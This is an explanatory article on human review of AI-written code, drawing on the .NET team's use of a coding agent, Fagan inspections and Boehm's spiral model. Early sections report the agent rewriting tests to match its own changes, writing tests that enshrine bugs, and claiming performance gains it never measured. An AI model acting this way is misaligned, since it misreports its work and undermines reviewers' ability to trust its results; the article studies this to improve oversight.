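# Human validation of AI-generated work and the spiral model of software development

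## What it means for a person to validate machine-made work

In human-in-the-loop validation, a person examines a machine-made result and accepts, changes or rejects it before anyone uses it. The result, generally called an artefact, may be a program, a mathematical proof, a research report or a proposed loan decision. The practice is older than today's AI systems, but it has become daily work for many programmers with the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and change code with little human input.

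GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, released one such agent, Copilot coding agent, in May 2025. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, immediately began using it on dotnet/runtime, the public code base at the core of Microsoft's .NET programming platform. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes on a web page where other people can read the altered lines, comment and ask for revisions. The shared code changes only when someone with authority merges the request, and that person can close it instead. By 22 March 2026 the maintainers had asked the agent for 878 pull requests, of which they had merged 535, closed 253 and left 90 open.

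One of the closed pull requests shows what a human reviewer contributes. In October 2025 Stephen Toub, an engineer on the .NET team, gave the agent an issue about regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. The .NET parser accepted some odd patterns, such as one that matches the start of a line repeated any number of times, and the issue was a proposal to reject them. The agent found the right places in the parser, made small, clean edits and updated the tests to match. When Toub read the changed tests, he saw that the old behaviour was deliberate, so he closed both the pull request and the issue. He does not count this as a failure, since finding it out by hand would have taken him several hours.

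Where a GitHub repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request cannot supply one; another reviewer must, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. By default, a person must also press a button before the automated build and tests run, because those runs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can now remove the person from either step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a March 2026 setting that removes the button press for teams that find it too slow. Since September, Copilot's own review can count towards the required approvals if an administrator turns that option on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

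### Verification and validation, reading and testing

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether an artefact meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it is what people needed. The regular-expression change would have passed verification because it did what the issue described, but it failed validation because the issue itself was mistaken. Comparing the code with the issue more carefully would never have exposed that mistake. In the phrase "human-in-the-loop validation", the word "validation" covers both kinds of checking. The distinction also applies outside software. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one they wanted.

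A reviewer can get evidence by reading the artefact or by running it, and each method misses some faults. In Toub's case, the agent had rewritten the tests to fit the new behaviour, so a passing run showed only that the code and the tests agreed. Toub also reports agent-written tests that treat an existing bug as the correct result, so a later fix will look like a fault. A reviewer can catch this only by reading the test code, which made up 65.7% of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests.

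Reviewers cannot judge other questions well by reading the code, especially questions about speed. The agent would claim that a change had doubled performance without measuring it. The .NET team merges no performance work without benchmark results, whoever wrote it. The agent once wrote several hundred lines for a new text-search strategy. Toub thought the work was very good, but measurement showed that the strategy was not worth adding, and the team dropped it.

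### Approving, monitoring and sampling

In the strict arrangement, no artefact passes until a person has decided on it. This requires one decision per artefact, and work queues when the person is busy.

In monitoring, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can interrupt or undo what it does. If that person stops paying attention, the work goes ahead unchecked, whereas it would be delayed if it needed their approval.

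In sampling, a person examines a random share of the results and draws conclusions about the rest. This works well for estimating how often a system goes wrong, but it is a poor way to stop any particular fault. If 2% of artefacts are faulty and a checker draws 50 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty artefact is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A perfect checker would therefore have a 64% chance of finding a fault. A checker who passes half of all faulty artefacts as good, which is a false acceptance rate of one half, would have a chance of only 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Every mode of oversight depends on the reviewer's false acceptance rate, which reviewers seldom know.

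Many writers use "human on the loop" to mean monitoring. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026) of the consultancy Thoughtworks instead applies it to people who maintain the specifications, automated checks and instructions that agents work under. In his usage, when a result is unsatisfactory, a person on the loop fixes the process that produced it, while a person in the loop fixes the artefact itself.

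The .NET team did a lot of both. It started in May 2025 with no instruction file for the agent and a firewall that stopped the agent from downloading what it needed to build the code. Before the first repairs to this set-up, 38.1% of pull requests succeeded (merged, as a share of those merged or closed), compared with 69% afterwards. Toub credits the preparation, which is probably right for the early jump. But over the following months the models also improved and the team got better at choosing tasks, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects.

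### Why the check falls to a person

Someone has to take responsibility for the result. Toub stresses that the .NET team owns everything it ships, whatever tool wrote it. GitHub requires a second reviewer, which prevents one person from both requesting a change and approving it.

People also know things that the agent does not. The .NET maintainers never test the exact wording of error messages, because a message may appear in another language on someone else's machine. They also avoid exposing internal parts of a library just to test them, since that makes the parts hard to change later. Agents broke both conventions until the team added them to the instruction file. Each written rule leaves reviewers with one less thing to catch. The regular-expression case was harder because the relevant knowledge was already in the repository's tests, and the agent edited those tests instead of treating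 them as a reason to stop.

The third reason is legal: the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect signs that it is wrong. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

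For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene. It requires approval of each result only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this two-person rule for police, border and asylum work. An ordinary pull request to a software library falls outside the high-risk class, so the duty to review it comes from the project's own rules.

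None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but legislators fast-tracked an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, to beat that deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates. The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

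The AI Act's automation-bias clause will probably have little effect. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They also think a duty about awareness would be hard to enforce.

### How well people checked software before AI

The nearest thing to a baseline for validating machine-made work is people checking one another's programs. Michael Fagan of IBM gave this practice its first well-known formal version. He had started in hardware, where, he later recalled, an error in the silicon meant scrapping the parts and making the batch again. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he applied that lesson to software and put the cost of early repairs at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of late ones.

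A Fagan inspection takes about four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each person first studies the material alone. Then they meet, and one of them, usually the coder, talks the group through every piece of logic at least once. The group looks only for errors and leaves solutions for later. Afterwards the author makes the repairs and the moderator confirms them. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

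Fagan's best-known figure is that inspections found 82% of the errors. It comes from a single program, 4,439 statements of COBOL that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna in 1975. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The 82% is therefore 38 out of the 46 errors found per thousand statements, and it leaves out any that nobody noticed. It also mainly measures verification. Fagan defined an error as something that causes a malfunction or prevents "expected or previously specified results", so the count would mostly have missed a program that correctly carried out a bad idea.

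Fagan also recommended inspecting about 150 lines of code an hour for systems programming, in sessions of no more than two hours because detection declines after that. The Aetna team inspected code much faster, at 539 statements an hour. The 82% was therefore not achieved at Fagan's recommended pace, and neither figure is a general law of reviewing. In a perhaps more telling comparison inside IBM, a sample of inspected code showed 38% fewer errors per thousand lines during later testing than a sample that had gone through less formal walk-throughs.

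Better evidence on pace comes from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's uncrewed planetary missions. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) examined 203 inspections done there between 1987 and 1990. On average, five people spent a total of 28 staff hours covering 35 pages and found 4 major and 13 minor defects. A defect took 1.1 hours to find and half an hour to fix, compared with 5 to 17 hours to fix one during formal testing.

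Teams found fewer defects per page when they covered more pages in a meeting. Meetings were limited to two hours, so covering more pages meant reading faster, and the laboratory advised moderators to cover no more than 40 pages. The pattern is consistent with faster reading causing teams to miss defects, but it does not prove this, because teams may have covered more pages when the documents were simpler or had fewer defects. Only 34 of the inspections covered source code; the rest covered requirements, designs and test documents.

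The laboratory also found that team inspections of code turned up about three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reviewer. The code was not randomly assigned to the two methods. However, all the audited code was new, while much of the inspected code was reused, which should if anything have given the single reviewers more defects to find.

Few projects still hold such meetings. By the mid-1990s, several studies had concluded that reviewers find most defects while preparing alone, which weakened the case for meeting. The meetings were replaced by what researchers call modern code review, in which one or more colleagues read a change in a web tool, in their own time, and leave comments. This usually takes the form of a pull request.

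*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pre-AI research on this lighter form of review. Reviewers are limited by their attention, and how much they detect depends on the size of a change, its spread across files and how it is presented. Besides catching defects, review spreads knowledge of the code, trains newcomers, keeps team members aware of each other's work and gives the project a point of control. A reviewer who approves an agent's work without studying it may lose most of these other benefits, even if the work has no defects.

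The agent's 535 merged pull requests added about 95,000 lines to dotnet/runtime in ten months. At Fagan's rates for preparation and meetings, a team of four would need roughly 5,600 working hours to inspect those lines, the equivalent of three people working full time for a year. The comparison is crude, since a modern line of C# is not equivalent to a 1970s statement and most of the lines were tests. But producing code now takes very little human effort. On a flight in January 2026, Toub opened nine pull requests from his phone. He estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of his spare attention had created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three of the nine were still open, partly because reviewers had not got to them. The team had run short of review capacity, the amount of work that the available reviewers can examine properly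 in a given time.

That shortage makes two questions urgent. The first is how many errors people catch when they check AI output, and under what conditions. The second is whether checking works better when a project moves in cycles that each end in a review and a decision about whether to continue, as in the spiral model that the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed in the 1980s. No study appears to have tested that model directly on AI-generated work, so an answer to the second question has to rest largely on analogy.

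## Boehm's spiral model and how review works in it

In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, Boehm (1988) described a process model as a way to decide what a project should do next and how long it should keep doing it. He was then chief scientist of the defence systems group at TRW, a large American contractor. He thought many software projects had run into serious trouble because they did reasonable things in the wrong order. In his spiral model, the team chooses the order by asking, at regular intervals, what is most likely to go wrong.

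### What was wrong with the older models

The earliest programmers wrote some code and then fixed it. Under this "code-and-fix" approach, repeated repairs left programs so badly structured that further repairs became very expensive. Even well-designed programs often failed to match what users needed, so the users rejected them or paid for a costly rebuild. Programmers also hadn't prepared for testing or later changes, which made the code even more expensive to fix.

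The waterfall model, influential from 1970, divides a project into successive stages such as requirements, design, coding and testing. A team finishes an early stage by completing a document. Boehm credited the model with removing many earlier difficulties and still preferred it for compilers and secure operating systems, but he thought it did harm when used for interactive programs. Teams wrote elaborate specifications of screens and decision aids that nobody yet understood, then built large quantities of unusable code. Reviewers could approve all these documents as complete without learning whether anyone would want the program.

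In evolutionary development, a team releases a small working product and extends it as people use it. This suits users who cannot say what they want but will know it when they see it. Boehm complained that the approach is hard to distinguish from code-and-fix. It also assumes that the early version can accommodate later changes. That assumption often fails when separately developed programs have to work together or when new software replaces a tangled old system piece by piece. Temporary workarounds can also become permanent. In one of Boehm's examples, programmers offer to make some equipment codes easier to read but learn that a committee has just made the existing codes the company standard.

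Boehm also considered tools that generate code from a formal specification, though in 1988 these existed only for small products in a few areas.

### One cycle, step by step

A cycle begins with some part of the product, which may be the overall concept or a single program. The team writes down its objectives for that part, such as speed or ease of change. It then lists the alternatives, such as two different designs, reusing existing code or buying a product, and the constraints, such as cost, schedule and the other systems the part must connect to.

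Next the team evaluates the alternatives against the objectives and constraints. This usually reveals uncertainties, and the important ones are the project's risks. The team then looks for a cheap way to resolve them, such as building a prototype, running a simulation, measuring a candidate product's performance or sending users a questionnaire.

The team's next step depends on the remaining risks. If the main risk is still the user interface or performance, the team writes a minimal specification and builds a more detailed prototype. If prototypes have settled those matters and the main risk is now how the components will fit together, the team proceeds much as in the waterfall model, validating each specification before moving on. Boehm applies the same rule to testing, planning and formal verification, each of which gets as much effort as the risk justifies.

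Each cycle ends with a review by the main people or organisations concerned with the product. They examine everything the cycle produced, along with the plan for the next cycle and the resources it needs. A review can be as small as a walk-through of one programmer's design, or it can bring together developers, customers, users and maintainers. Its main purpose is to get everyone concerned to agree on and commit to the approach for the next phase. While someone reviewing a pull request mostly decides whether to accept finished work, reviewers in a spiral also decide whether the next piece of work is worth funding.

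In Boehm's account, a spiral starts from a hypothesis that software could improve some operation. The project stops whenever the hypothesis fails, for instance because a better commercial product has appeared. Otherwise, the project ends with installation, and the team tests the hypothesis by observing the software in use.

Osterweil (2011), in *A Process Programmer Looks at the Spiral Model*, translated the cycle into a formal language for describing processes. In his version, the review is a condition checked after the planning step. If the check fails, the whole cycle runs again, with everything earlier cycles produced as input. The translation reveals an ambiguity in the original. For Boehm, a successful review commits people to another cycle, whereas in Osterweil's version an unsuccessful review leads to another cycle. Both happen on real projects, and reviewers need to know whether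 they are approving further investment or asking for more work on the same problem.

Boehm drew the process as a line winding outwards from a centre. The angle shows how far the team has got through the current cycle, and the radius shows the total cost so far. After a full turn, the team is back at the same kind of activity but has spent more money, so stopping the project costs least at an early review. The radius does not measure quality or the work remaining, and Boehm admitted he had not drawn it to scale.

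### The TRW Software Productivity System

Boehm's main example is the TRW Software Productivity System, a set of tools and equipment for the company's own programmers. *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* (Boehm, Lane and colleagues, 2014) dates the spiral idea to 1978 and its first successful use to 1981, when Boehm led the development of a TRW software environment.

Round 0 was a feasibility study by five people working part-time for two or three months, about two man-months in all. They had a vague objective, to increase software productivity significantly at reasonable cost and within TRW's culture and security rules. The alternatives included changes to management, training and offices as well as tools, so the round could have ended with a decision to write no software. They saw two risks, that the available improvements would make little difference and that any effective ones would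 clash with the way TRW worked. To assess these risks, they interviewed developers and managers, used a cost model to see which factors mattered most, and studied past projects that had gone unusually well.

They concluded that a mix of measures could double productivity in five years. They also ruled out a single time-sharing computer for the whole company, because TRW's projects had different security classifications. At the end, TRW funded only the next phase, a six-person task force for six months.

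Round 1 took 12 man-months. The team now had a numerical objective of doubling productivity in five years at $10,000 a person. The risks had also become specific. TRW's own local network, which it preferred to use, might not perform well enough for the price, and workstations might cost too much. The team measured a prototype of the network that another project was developing, projected workstation prices and visited other organisations. It settled on private offices with personal terminals connected to shared minicomputers and put off choosing the operating system and the tools.

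This time TRW committed to much more than a plan. It agreed to build a prototype environment, with a planned team of 15 for a year, and to use it on an upcoming 100-person project. It also set up a steering group to keep the tools from becoming too specific to that project.

In Round 2 the team wrote the top-level requirements. Several of these depended on the choice of operating system, so the team ran a small extra spiral to settle it and committed early to Unix. The other risks included tools that only experts could use and a mismatch with the needs of the test project. The team surveyed organisations that already used Unix and involved people from the test project in the requirements work. They shifted the emphasis towards tools for the early stages of development, which the test project was about to enter. The round ended with a commitment to proceed with the plans.

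Later rounds show how risk set the level of detail. For a tool that traced requirements through to code and tests, the designers worked out the "undo" options and the escape keys in full, because mistakes there would have been serious, but barely sketched the help messages. While designing another tool, they noticed that they could reuse parts of the tracing tool. This exposed problems they had not considered, so they revised the requirements before writing code they would have had to redo.

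The finished system grew to over 300 tools and 1.3 million instructions, 93% of them reused from earlier software. More than 25 projects used all or part of it. Boehm reports that every project using the full system raised its productivity by at least 50%, and that most doubled it.

Those gains are weaker evidence for the spiral than they appear. They were measured against a cost model's predictions of how productive the same projects would have been with traditional methods, so they depend on the model's accuracy. More importantly, the figures measure the benefit of having the tools, so we can't tell from them whether TRW would have built worse tools, or spent more on them, by following a waterfall.

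The reviews also missed an important risk. Boehm's team underestimated how many projects would refuse a Unix-based system because their own software had to run on something else, so fewer TRW projects than expected used the system. The team may have misjudged this partly because the people who helped with the requirements in Round 2 came from the test project. The steering group was meant to prevent this kind of narrowness, but evidently it was not enough.

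### Six invariants and their look-alikes

By 2000 many organisations said they used the spiral model, but Boehm thought some of them were mistaken. He blamed part of the confusion on his own diagram, which had led people to think that a project follows a single spiral, performs every step in order and never goes back on a decision. *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) therefore lists six "invariants", properties that every spiral process must have, and pairs them with "hazardous spiral look-alikes", processes that resemble a spiral but lack one of these properties.

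| What a spiral process must do | Look-alikes this excludes |
|---|---|
| Work out requirements, plans, design and key code together | A series of small waterfalls on a project whose requirements are still uncertain |
| Cover objectives, constraints, alternatives, risks, review and commitment in every cycle | Phases that leave out users, developers or maintainers |
| Let risk decide how much effort each activity gets | Incremental work that ignores risk, or a fine plan with no commitment to managing the risks in it |
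| Let risk decide how detailed each artefact is | Complete specifications for screens, bought-in products or decisions better left for later |
| Manage commitment through three "anchor point" milestones | Evolutionary development with no architecture for the product's whole life |
| Attend to the whole system and its later life as well as the first software release | Design methods that take no account of performance or cost |

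The case for working on requirements and design together comes from a TRW contract of the early 1980s. A large government organisation wanted an information system for more than a thousand users. TRW and the customer surveyed the users, did a simplified performance analysis and wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After 2,000 pages of requirements, the software architects found that only a highly customised design could respond that quickly. The design needed more than 25 minicomputers to predict users' requests and keep the data ready, and it brought the estimated cost to nearly $100 million.

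The two sides then built and tested a prototype, which showed that a response time of four seconds would satisfy users 90% of the time. A simpler design could deliver that for $30 million. As with the .NET proposal on regular expressions, the mistake was in the requirement, so checking the design against the contract would have missed it. The two sides could easily have built the prototype before the 2,000 pages were written.

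A review can also go wrong because the wrong people attend. In a digital library project at the University of Southern California, participants in the first review approved a fast image viewer that ran well only on Windows, although many of the library's users had Macintosh or Unix machines. Early indications were that versions for those machines would follow soon, but they did not. The team wasted a good deal of effort on the viewer before dropping it at a later review. Boehm argues that a Macintosh or Unix user in the early discussions would have led the team to check this sooner. He asks that representatives know what their organisations need and have the authority to make commitments that those organisations will honour.

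Boehm illustrates the whole-system rule with the magazine *Scientific American*, which wanted to reduce errors, delays and costs in processing its subscriptions. Its software contractor replaced the punched-card tabulating machines with a computer, because that was the part of the problem software could solve. Most of the trouble had come from the clerical work around those machines, and the new system made that work harder, so errors, delays and costs rose. Boehm believes, with hindsight, that a review of the business case would have stopped the project.

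### Three milestones for commitment

The three anchor point milestones give a sponsor fixed points at which to compare progress or decide on a large commitment, which the original spiral lacked.

At the first milestone, Life Cycle Objectives, reviewers ask whether at least one way of building the system makes business sense. By the second, Life Cycle Architecture, the project must have chosen one and resolved each major risk or adopted an acceptable plan for managing it. Large projects usually add most of their staff and money after this point. The third, Initial Operational Capability, comes when the software, the site and the users are ready for the system to go into service. Boehm likens the three milestones to getting engaged, getting married and having a first child.

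For the first two milestones, the developers must supply the plans, requirements, design and prototype results, along with a "feasibility rationale", which is an argument that the proposed system would meet its requirements and support its intended use within the budget and schedule. If the argument fails, the developers have to rework the package. The rationale gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, which is more useful than the documents alone.

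*The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, the 2014 successor to the spiral model, requires independent experts to examine the evidence for feasibility and treats any gap in that evidence as a risk. Depending on how serious the risk is, the project can proceed, merge phases, go back or stop. Boehm and his co-authors made these changes partly because the first version had proved "too easy to misinterpret".

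Boehm compares this way of funding a project to stud poker, where a player pays a little to see the first cards and after each round either folds or pays to see more. The alternative is to bet all the chips at the start, which is how he thought the Pentagon's budget process worked. The analogy holds only if the sponsor can actually stop the project, and a sponsor who has already announced the finished product may find that very hard.

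### Risk exposure, and how much testing is enough

Boehm ranks risks by their exposure, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

RE = P(loss) × S(loss)

He uses this to decide how long to test a product before releasing it. Further testing lowers the exposure from defects, because fewer defects remain and the worst ones have probably gone. It also raises the exposure from delay, because a competitor may arrive first and the remaining share of the market is worth less. If *t* is the time spent testing, the total is

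RE(*t*) = P(defect loss) × S(defect loss) + P(delay loss) × S(delay loss),

where all four quantities can change with *t*. The best time to release is when this total is lowest. At that point, a little more testing would add as much exposure from delay as it removed from defects.

For example, suppose that an untested product has a 40% chance of containing a fault that would cost $1 million, and that each week of testing halves that chance. Each week of delay also adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing $200,000 in sales. The total exposure is $400,000 with no testing, $140,000 after two weeks, $105,000 after four and about $126,000 after six, so the team should release after four weeks. If the fault would cost $10 million instead, the best release time is only three weeks later, at seven weeks, because each week of testing halves the remaining risk of a fault.

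Real projects rarely have such precise numbers. Boehm notes that an organisation needs a fair amount of calibrated experience before it can estimate these probabilities and losses. The formula is probably less useful for setting a release date than for showing whether to release earlier or later. It explains, for instance, why an internet start-up should stop testing much earlier than the maker of software for a nuclear power plant.

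The same reasoning applies to written specifications. Boehm would specify the interface between hardware and software exactly, since a mismatch there could be dangerous. He would leave screen layout open, since it is easy to change later and a contract can lock in a bad layout. One specification for a text editor required a button in the window for every operation, and the buttons left too little room to read the text.

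### Boehm's own warnings

The most serious weakness Boehm acknowledges in his 1988 paper is that the spiral model depends on developers who can recognise risk. Experienced developers describe the dangerous parts of a system in detail and leave the routine parts for later. An inexperienced team, or one that has bid too low for the work, may instead describe the parts it understands in detail and say little about the rest. Boehm warns that such a project gives "an illusion of progress" while it heads for disaster, unless experienced people review the specification and see what is missing.

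Requiring the same level of detail everywhere would reduce this danger and let less experienced reviewers check some of the material adequately. However, it would also take up a great deal of the experts' time, because they would have to search for the critical issues among unimportant details. They might still miss some, since a confident reference to some new and poorly understood technology can hide a hard problem in a document that looks complete. Boehm prefers uneven detail and expert reviewers, which is reasonable for a company with enough experts but makes the quality of the whole process depend on a few people.

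A specification also has to suit its readers. An expert designer may need very little documentation, but the less experienced programmers who implement the design need much more. Reviewers have to judge the specification with those programmers in mind.

Boehm also admitted that the model was unfinished, and listed the nature and objectives of its reviews among the things that still needed fuller definition. He suggested that organisations not ready for the full spiral could adopt one part of it by listing the project's ten greatest risks, planning a response to each, and going over the list every month.

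### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence for the spiral model comes from people who used it and were pleased with the result. At a workshop in February 2000, the consultancy C-Bridge described building online shopping and business systems in 12 to 24 weeks. Xerox described using the anchor points to coordinate the development of its printers' hardware and software, and several aerospace and telecommunications companies also reported successes. These reports make it credible that capable organisations can work this way, but they have no control groups, and companies have little reason to present their failures at a workshop.

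*The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* compares two invented programmes, based on what had happened on projects elsewhere. Each aims to let one operator control four drones. The sequential programme costs $3 billion and takes 80 months, while the one that follows the book's principles costs $1 billion and takes 42. In both, it turns out that an operator can manage only one drone. The comparison explains the reasoning behind the model well, but its figures are not measurements. The book also states that the model has worked out better across many projects than what the participants had experienced before, but this too is the developers' own assessment.

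The model's flexibility makes it harder to test. Boehm calls it a "process model generator", because different risks lead to different processes, and under some conditions the result is a waterfall. Osterweil presents both the waterfall and Scrum, a popular method of working in short, fixed periods, as elaborations of the spiral. He takes this breadth as a sign of the model's depth. But supporters can also count almost any successful project in the spiral's favour and explain a failed one as a look-alike.

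The invariants partly solve this problem, because outsiders can check them while a project is still running. They can see, for example, whether users attended the reviews or whether anyone acted on the list of risks. A fair test would score many projects this way before anyone knew their outcomes, but the speakers at the workshop chose their cases afterwards.

### The Pentagon adopts the spiral

The US Department of Defense ran the largest trial of the spiral model. In the late 1990s, its programmes took almost a decade on average to deliver a first version to troops. A new purchasing policy, Instruction 5000.2, called for delivering systems in successive blocks, with an "iterative spiral approach" inside each block. This combination was called evolutionary acquisition.

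About sixty officials, contractors and researchers met in September 2000 to work out how to apply the policy. According to *Spiral Development and Evolutionary Acquisition* (Hansen, Foreman and colleagues, 2001), some of them were still debating basic definitions. Speakers mentioned many spiral projects but described only one, a military exercise, in enough detail to show what made it spiral. No one there represented the organisations that would receive the systems, even though the method depends on involving users.

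Money was a larger obstacle. One speaker said that industry would not accept spiral development under a fixed-price contract, since neither side knows at the start exactly what the contractor will deliver. Annual budgets also did not match the cycles of a spiral. An Air Force officer counted 24 reviews within his service's Pentagon offices before a project could begin, a process that took two to five years. Adding more reviews would not help if the reviewers could not commit money. The workshop therefore recommended giving project teams authority over budgets and requirements.

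Hansen and colleagues also concluded that if one of the new contracts sets only a general goal, a sum of money and a deadline, no project under it can ever "fail". Flexible requirements let a team learn as it goes, but they can leave reviewers without definite criteria for judging its work. Boehm's milestones would have helped, and one of the workshop's groups recommended adopting them.

In May 2003 the department made spiral development its preferred way of carrying out the policy. Teams would start with the capability they wanted and work out the final requirements through demonstrations and user feedback. The research organisation RAND studied five space programmes for the Air Force and reported in 2006 that there was little objective evidence for judging the policy. It added that nearly everyone agreed full adoption would require a major overhaul of budgeting, cost analysis and requirements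 management.

Two drone programmes show how little can be inferred from the label "spiral". Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, was originally meant to be a spiral development effort, according to IDA (2011), a research institute that advises the Pentagon. *Evolutionary Acquisition* (Novak, Sthultz and colleagues, 2004) recommended wider use of the approach and included Global Hawk as one of three Air Force case studies. But in 2002 the programme had switched to a larger aircraft and begun to overlap its development, testing and production. Production started in July 2004 with immature technology. Within a year, engineers had authorised more than 2,000 changes to a set of 1,400 drawings.

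GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006), an audit for Congress, found that Global Hawk's unit cost had risen 75% and that the planned number of aircraft had fallen 19%. The Predator drone program had taken a more structured approach, adding capability in increments, and had only minor cost growth and delays. GAO concluded that the incremental approach worked better, so its findings are evidence against Global Hawk's overlapping schedule more than against working in cycles. In Boehm's terms, the Global Hawk program committed to production before it had resolved its design risks, which the architecture milestone should prevent. However, the comparison covers only two aircraft, which also differed in technological maturity, leadership and funding.

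Dillard and Ford (2007), in *From Amorphous to Defined*, used a computer simulation to compare developing a system in successive blocks with developing it in one step. The blocks delivered some capability earlier, but the full system arrived later and cost more because the overlapping blocks led to duplicated work, rework, errors and a backlog of decisions. Running more blocks at once means more activities to coordinate and more decisions to make, a problem that success stories tend to omit, although the simulation's results depend on its builders' assumptions.

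Dillard and Ford also looked at two real missile programmes. The Army Tactical Missile System, which the Army developed in increments using mature technology, arrived on time and on budget. The Javelin anti-tank missile, developed in one step with immature technology, was late and over budget. Because the programmes differed in both technology and method, comparing them cannot show which mattered more. Dillard and Ford think mature technology is central to making evolutionary acquisition work. They expect the approach to be most useful for products that are easy to change and cost almost nothing to reproduce, which describes software much better than missiles.

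## Applying the spiral model to AI-generated work

Boehm had already considered machine-written code in his 1988 paper, which discusses the "transform model" that other researchers had proposed five years earlier. In this model, engineers write a formal specification of the product as they first understand it, and a tool converts the specification into a program that satisfies it. If the program runs too slowly, they tell the tool what to optimise. They then use the program, correct the specification based on that experience and generate the program again.

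Under this model, every change goes into the specification, and the tool rewrites the code from scratch. Nobody patches the code, so its structure cannot decay as it did under code-and-fix. The engineers also save the time they would have spent on separate design, coding and testing.

Boehm saw three obstacles. The tools worked only for small products in a few areas, such as spreadsheets. The model assumed, as evolutionary development did, that users' systems could absorb changes nobody had planned for. Someone would also have to keep the tool's knowledge up to date, because to choose a database for each new specification, it would need the cost, features and performance of every database on the market.

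He nevertheless thought that the spiral model could accommodate such tools. Depending on the risks, a team could use them to make quick prototypes or to generate the product itself. If the requirements were very stable and errors would do serious harm, he expected the spiral to turn into precise specification followed by formal derivation of the program.

Coding agents have largely overcome the limit on size, as the .NET team's experience shows, but they lack the transform model's guarantee that the program will satisfy the specification. With that guarantee, people need only validate the specification. An agent usually works from ordinary language and can misread it, so people have to verify the program as well. On dotnet/runtime, the agent also edits existing code instead of regenerating it, so the code can still deteriorate with repeated edits.

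### One cycle with a coding agent

An agent can help with every step of Boehm's cycle, but each step still needs something from a person.

| Step in the cycle | What the agent can do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives, alternatives and constraints | Draft them, search the existing code, list products to buy or reuse | Decide what they want and supply constraints that nobody has written down |
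| Evaluate the alternatives and find the risks | Compare designs and list possible failures | Rank the risks and look for missing ones |
| Resolve the main risks | Build prototypes, run simulations, measure performance | Choose the question and judge the answer |
| Build | Write the code and most of the tests | Fix the expected results of the important tests beforehand |
| Plan the next cycle | Draft a plan | Check that enough reviewers will be free |
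| Review and commit | Summarise the changes and run the checks | Decide whether to go on, and answer for the decision |

The order matters most in the building step, because a passing run is evidence that the work meets the requirement only if a person wrote down the expected result beforehand.

TRW's team summarised each round in a short table with headings from objectives to commitment, and later projects adopted the table as a template. Boehm valued it as a record of why the designers made their choices. It would be even more useful with an agent, which starts a new session without any record of earlier decisions unless someone gives it a file.

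### An illustrative example: automatic refunds

In this invented example, an online shop wants to refund customers automatically. Last year it received 5,000 requests for refunds of £50 or less within 30 days of purchase. Staff spent six minutes on each, which cost £7,500 at £15 an hour. The owner proposes to pay all such requests immediately.

In the first cycle, the main risk is that the rule is wrong, however well the agent codes it. The owner can check this without refund software. An agent writes a throwaway script that applies the rule to last year's requests and lists those the rule would have paid but staff refused. An automatic test confirms that the script has read all 5,000 records. The owner barely looks at the script, but she closely reads the rule and the 400 refusals on the list. Paying them, at an average of £30 each, would have cost £12,000, more than the rule would have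 saved in staff time.

She notices that in 320 of these cases the customer never sent the goods back. If the rule requires the warehouse to scan the returned parcel before a refund is issued, the cost of wrong refunds falls to £2,400. She decides to pay for a prototype of the amended rule. If the staff had refused requests for reasons that no simple rule could capture, she could have stopped there, after an afternoon's work.

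In the second cycle, the main risk is paying a refund twice. This could happen if the payment company carries out an instruction but its reply gets lost, so the shop's software tries again. The agent builds a small prototype that uses the payment company's test system, where no real money moves, and breaks the connection just before the reply arrives. The prototype pays the refund twice, so the agent gives every refund a unique reference that lets the payment company ignore repeated instructions.

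The shop's programmer closely reads the 60 lines that send and record payments, along with the payment tests, whose expected results she had written in advance. She leaves rounding, date calculations and email wording to automated tests, because mistakes there would be small and easy to reverse. The owner and the person responsible for the shop's bank account agree to a trial with real money.

Customers may behave differently once refunds are automatic, and last year's records cannot show how. In the third cycle, the shop therefore tries the system on half of the requests for four weeks, about 190 in all, with a daily spending cap and an off switch. The programmer reads the code for the cap and the switch closely because they limit the damage from any other fault. Automated tests check that the rest of the shop's software still works. Staff open every returned parcel and check the contents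 against the refund.

They find six empty boxes, which the warehouse scan missed because it records only that a parcel has arrived. The owner keeps automatic refunds for long-standing customers and has staff handle the other requests again until the warehouse can confirm what is in each box.

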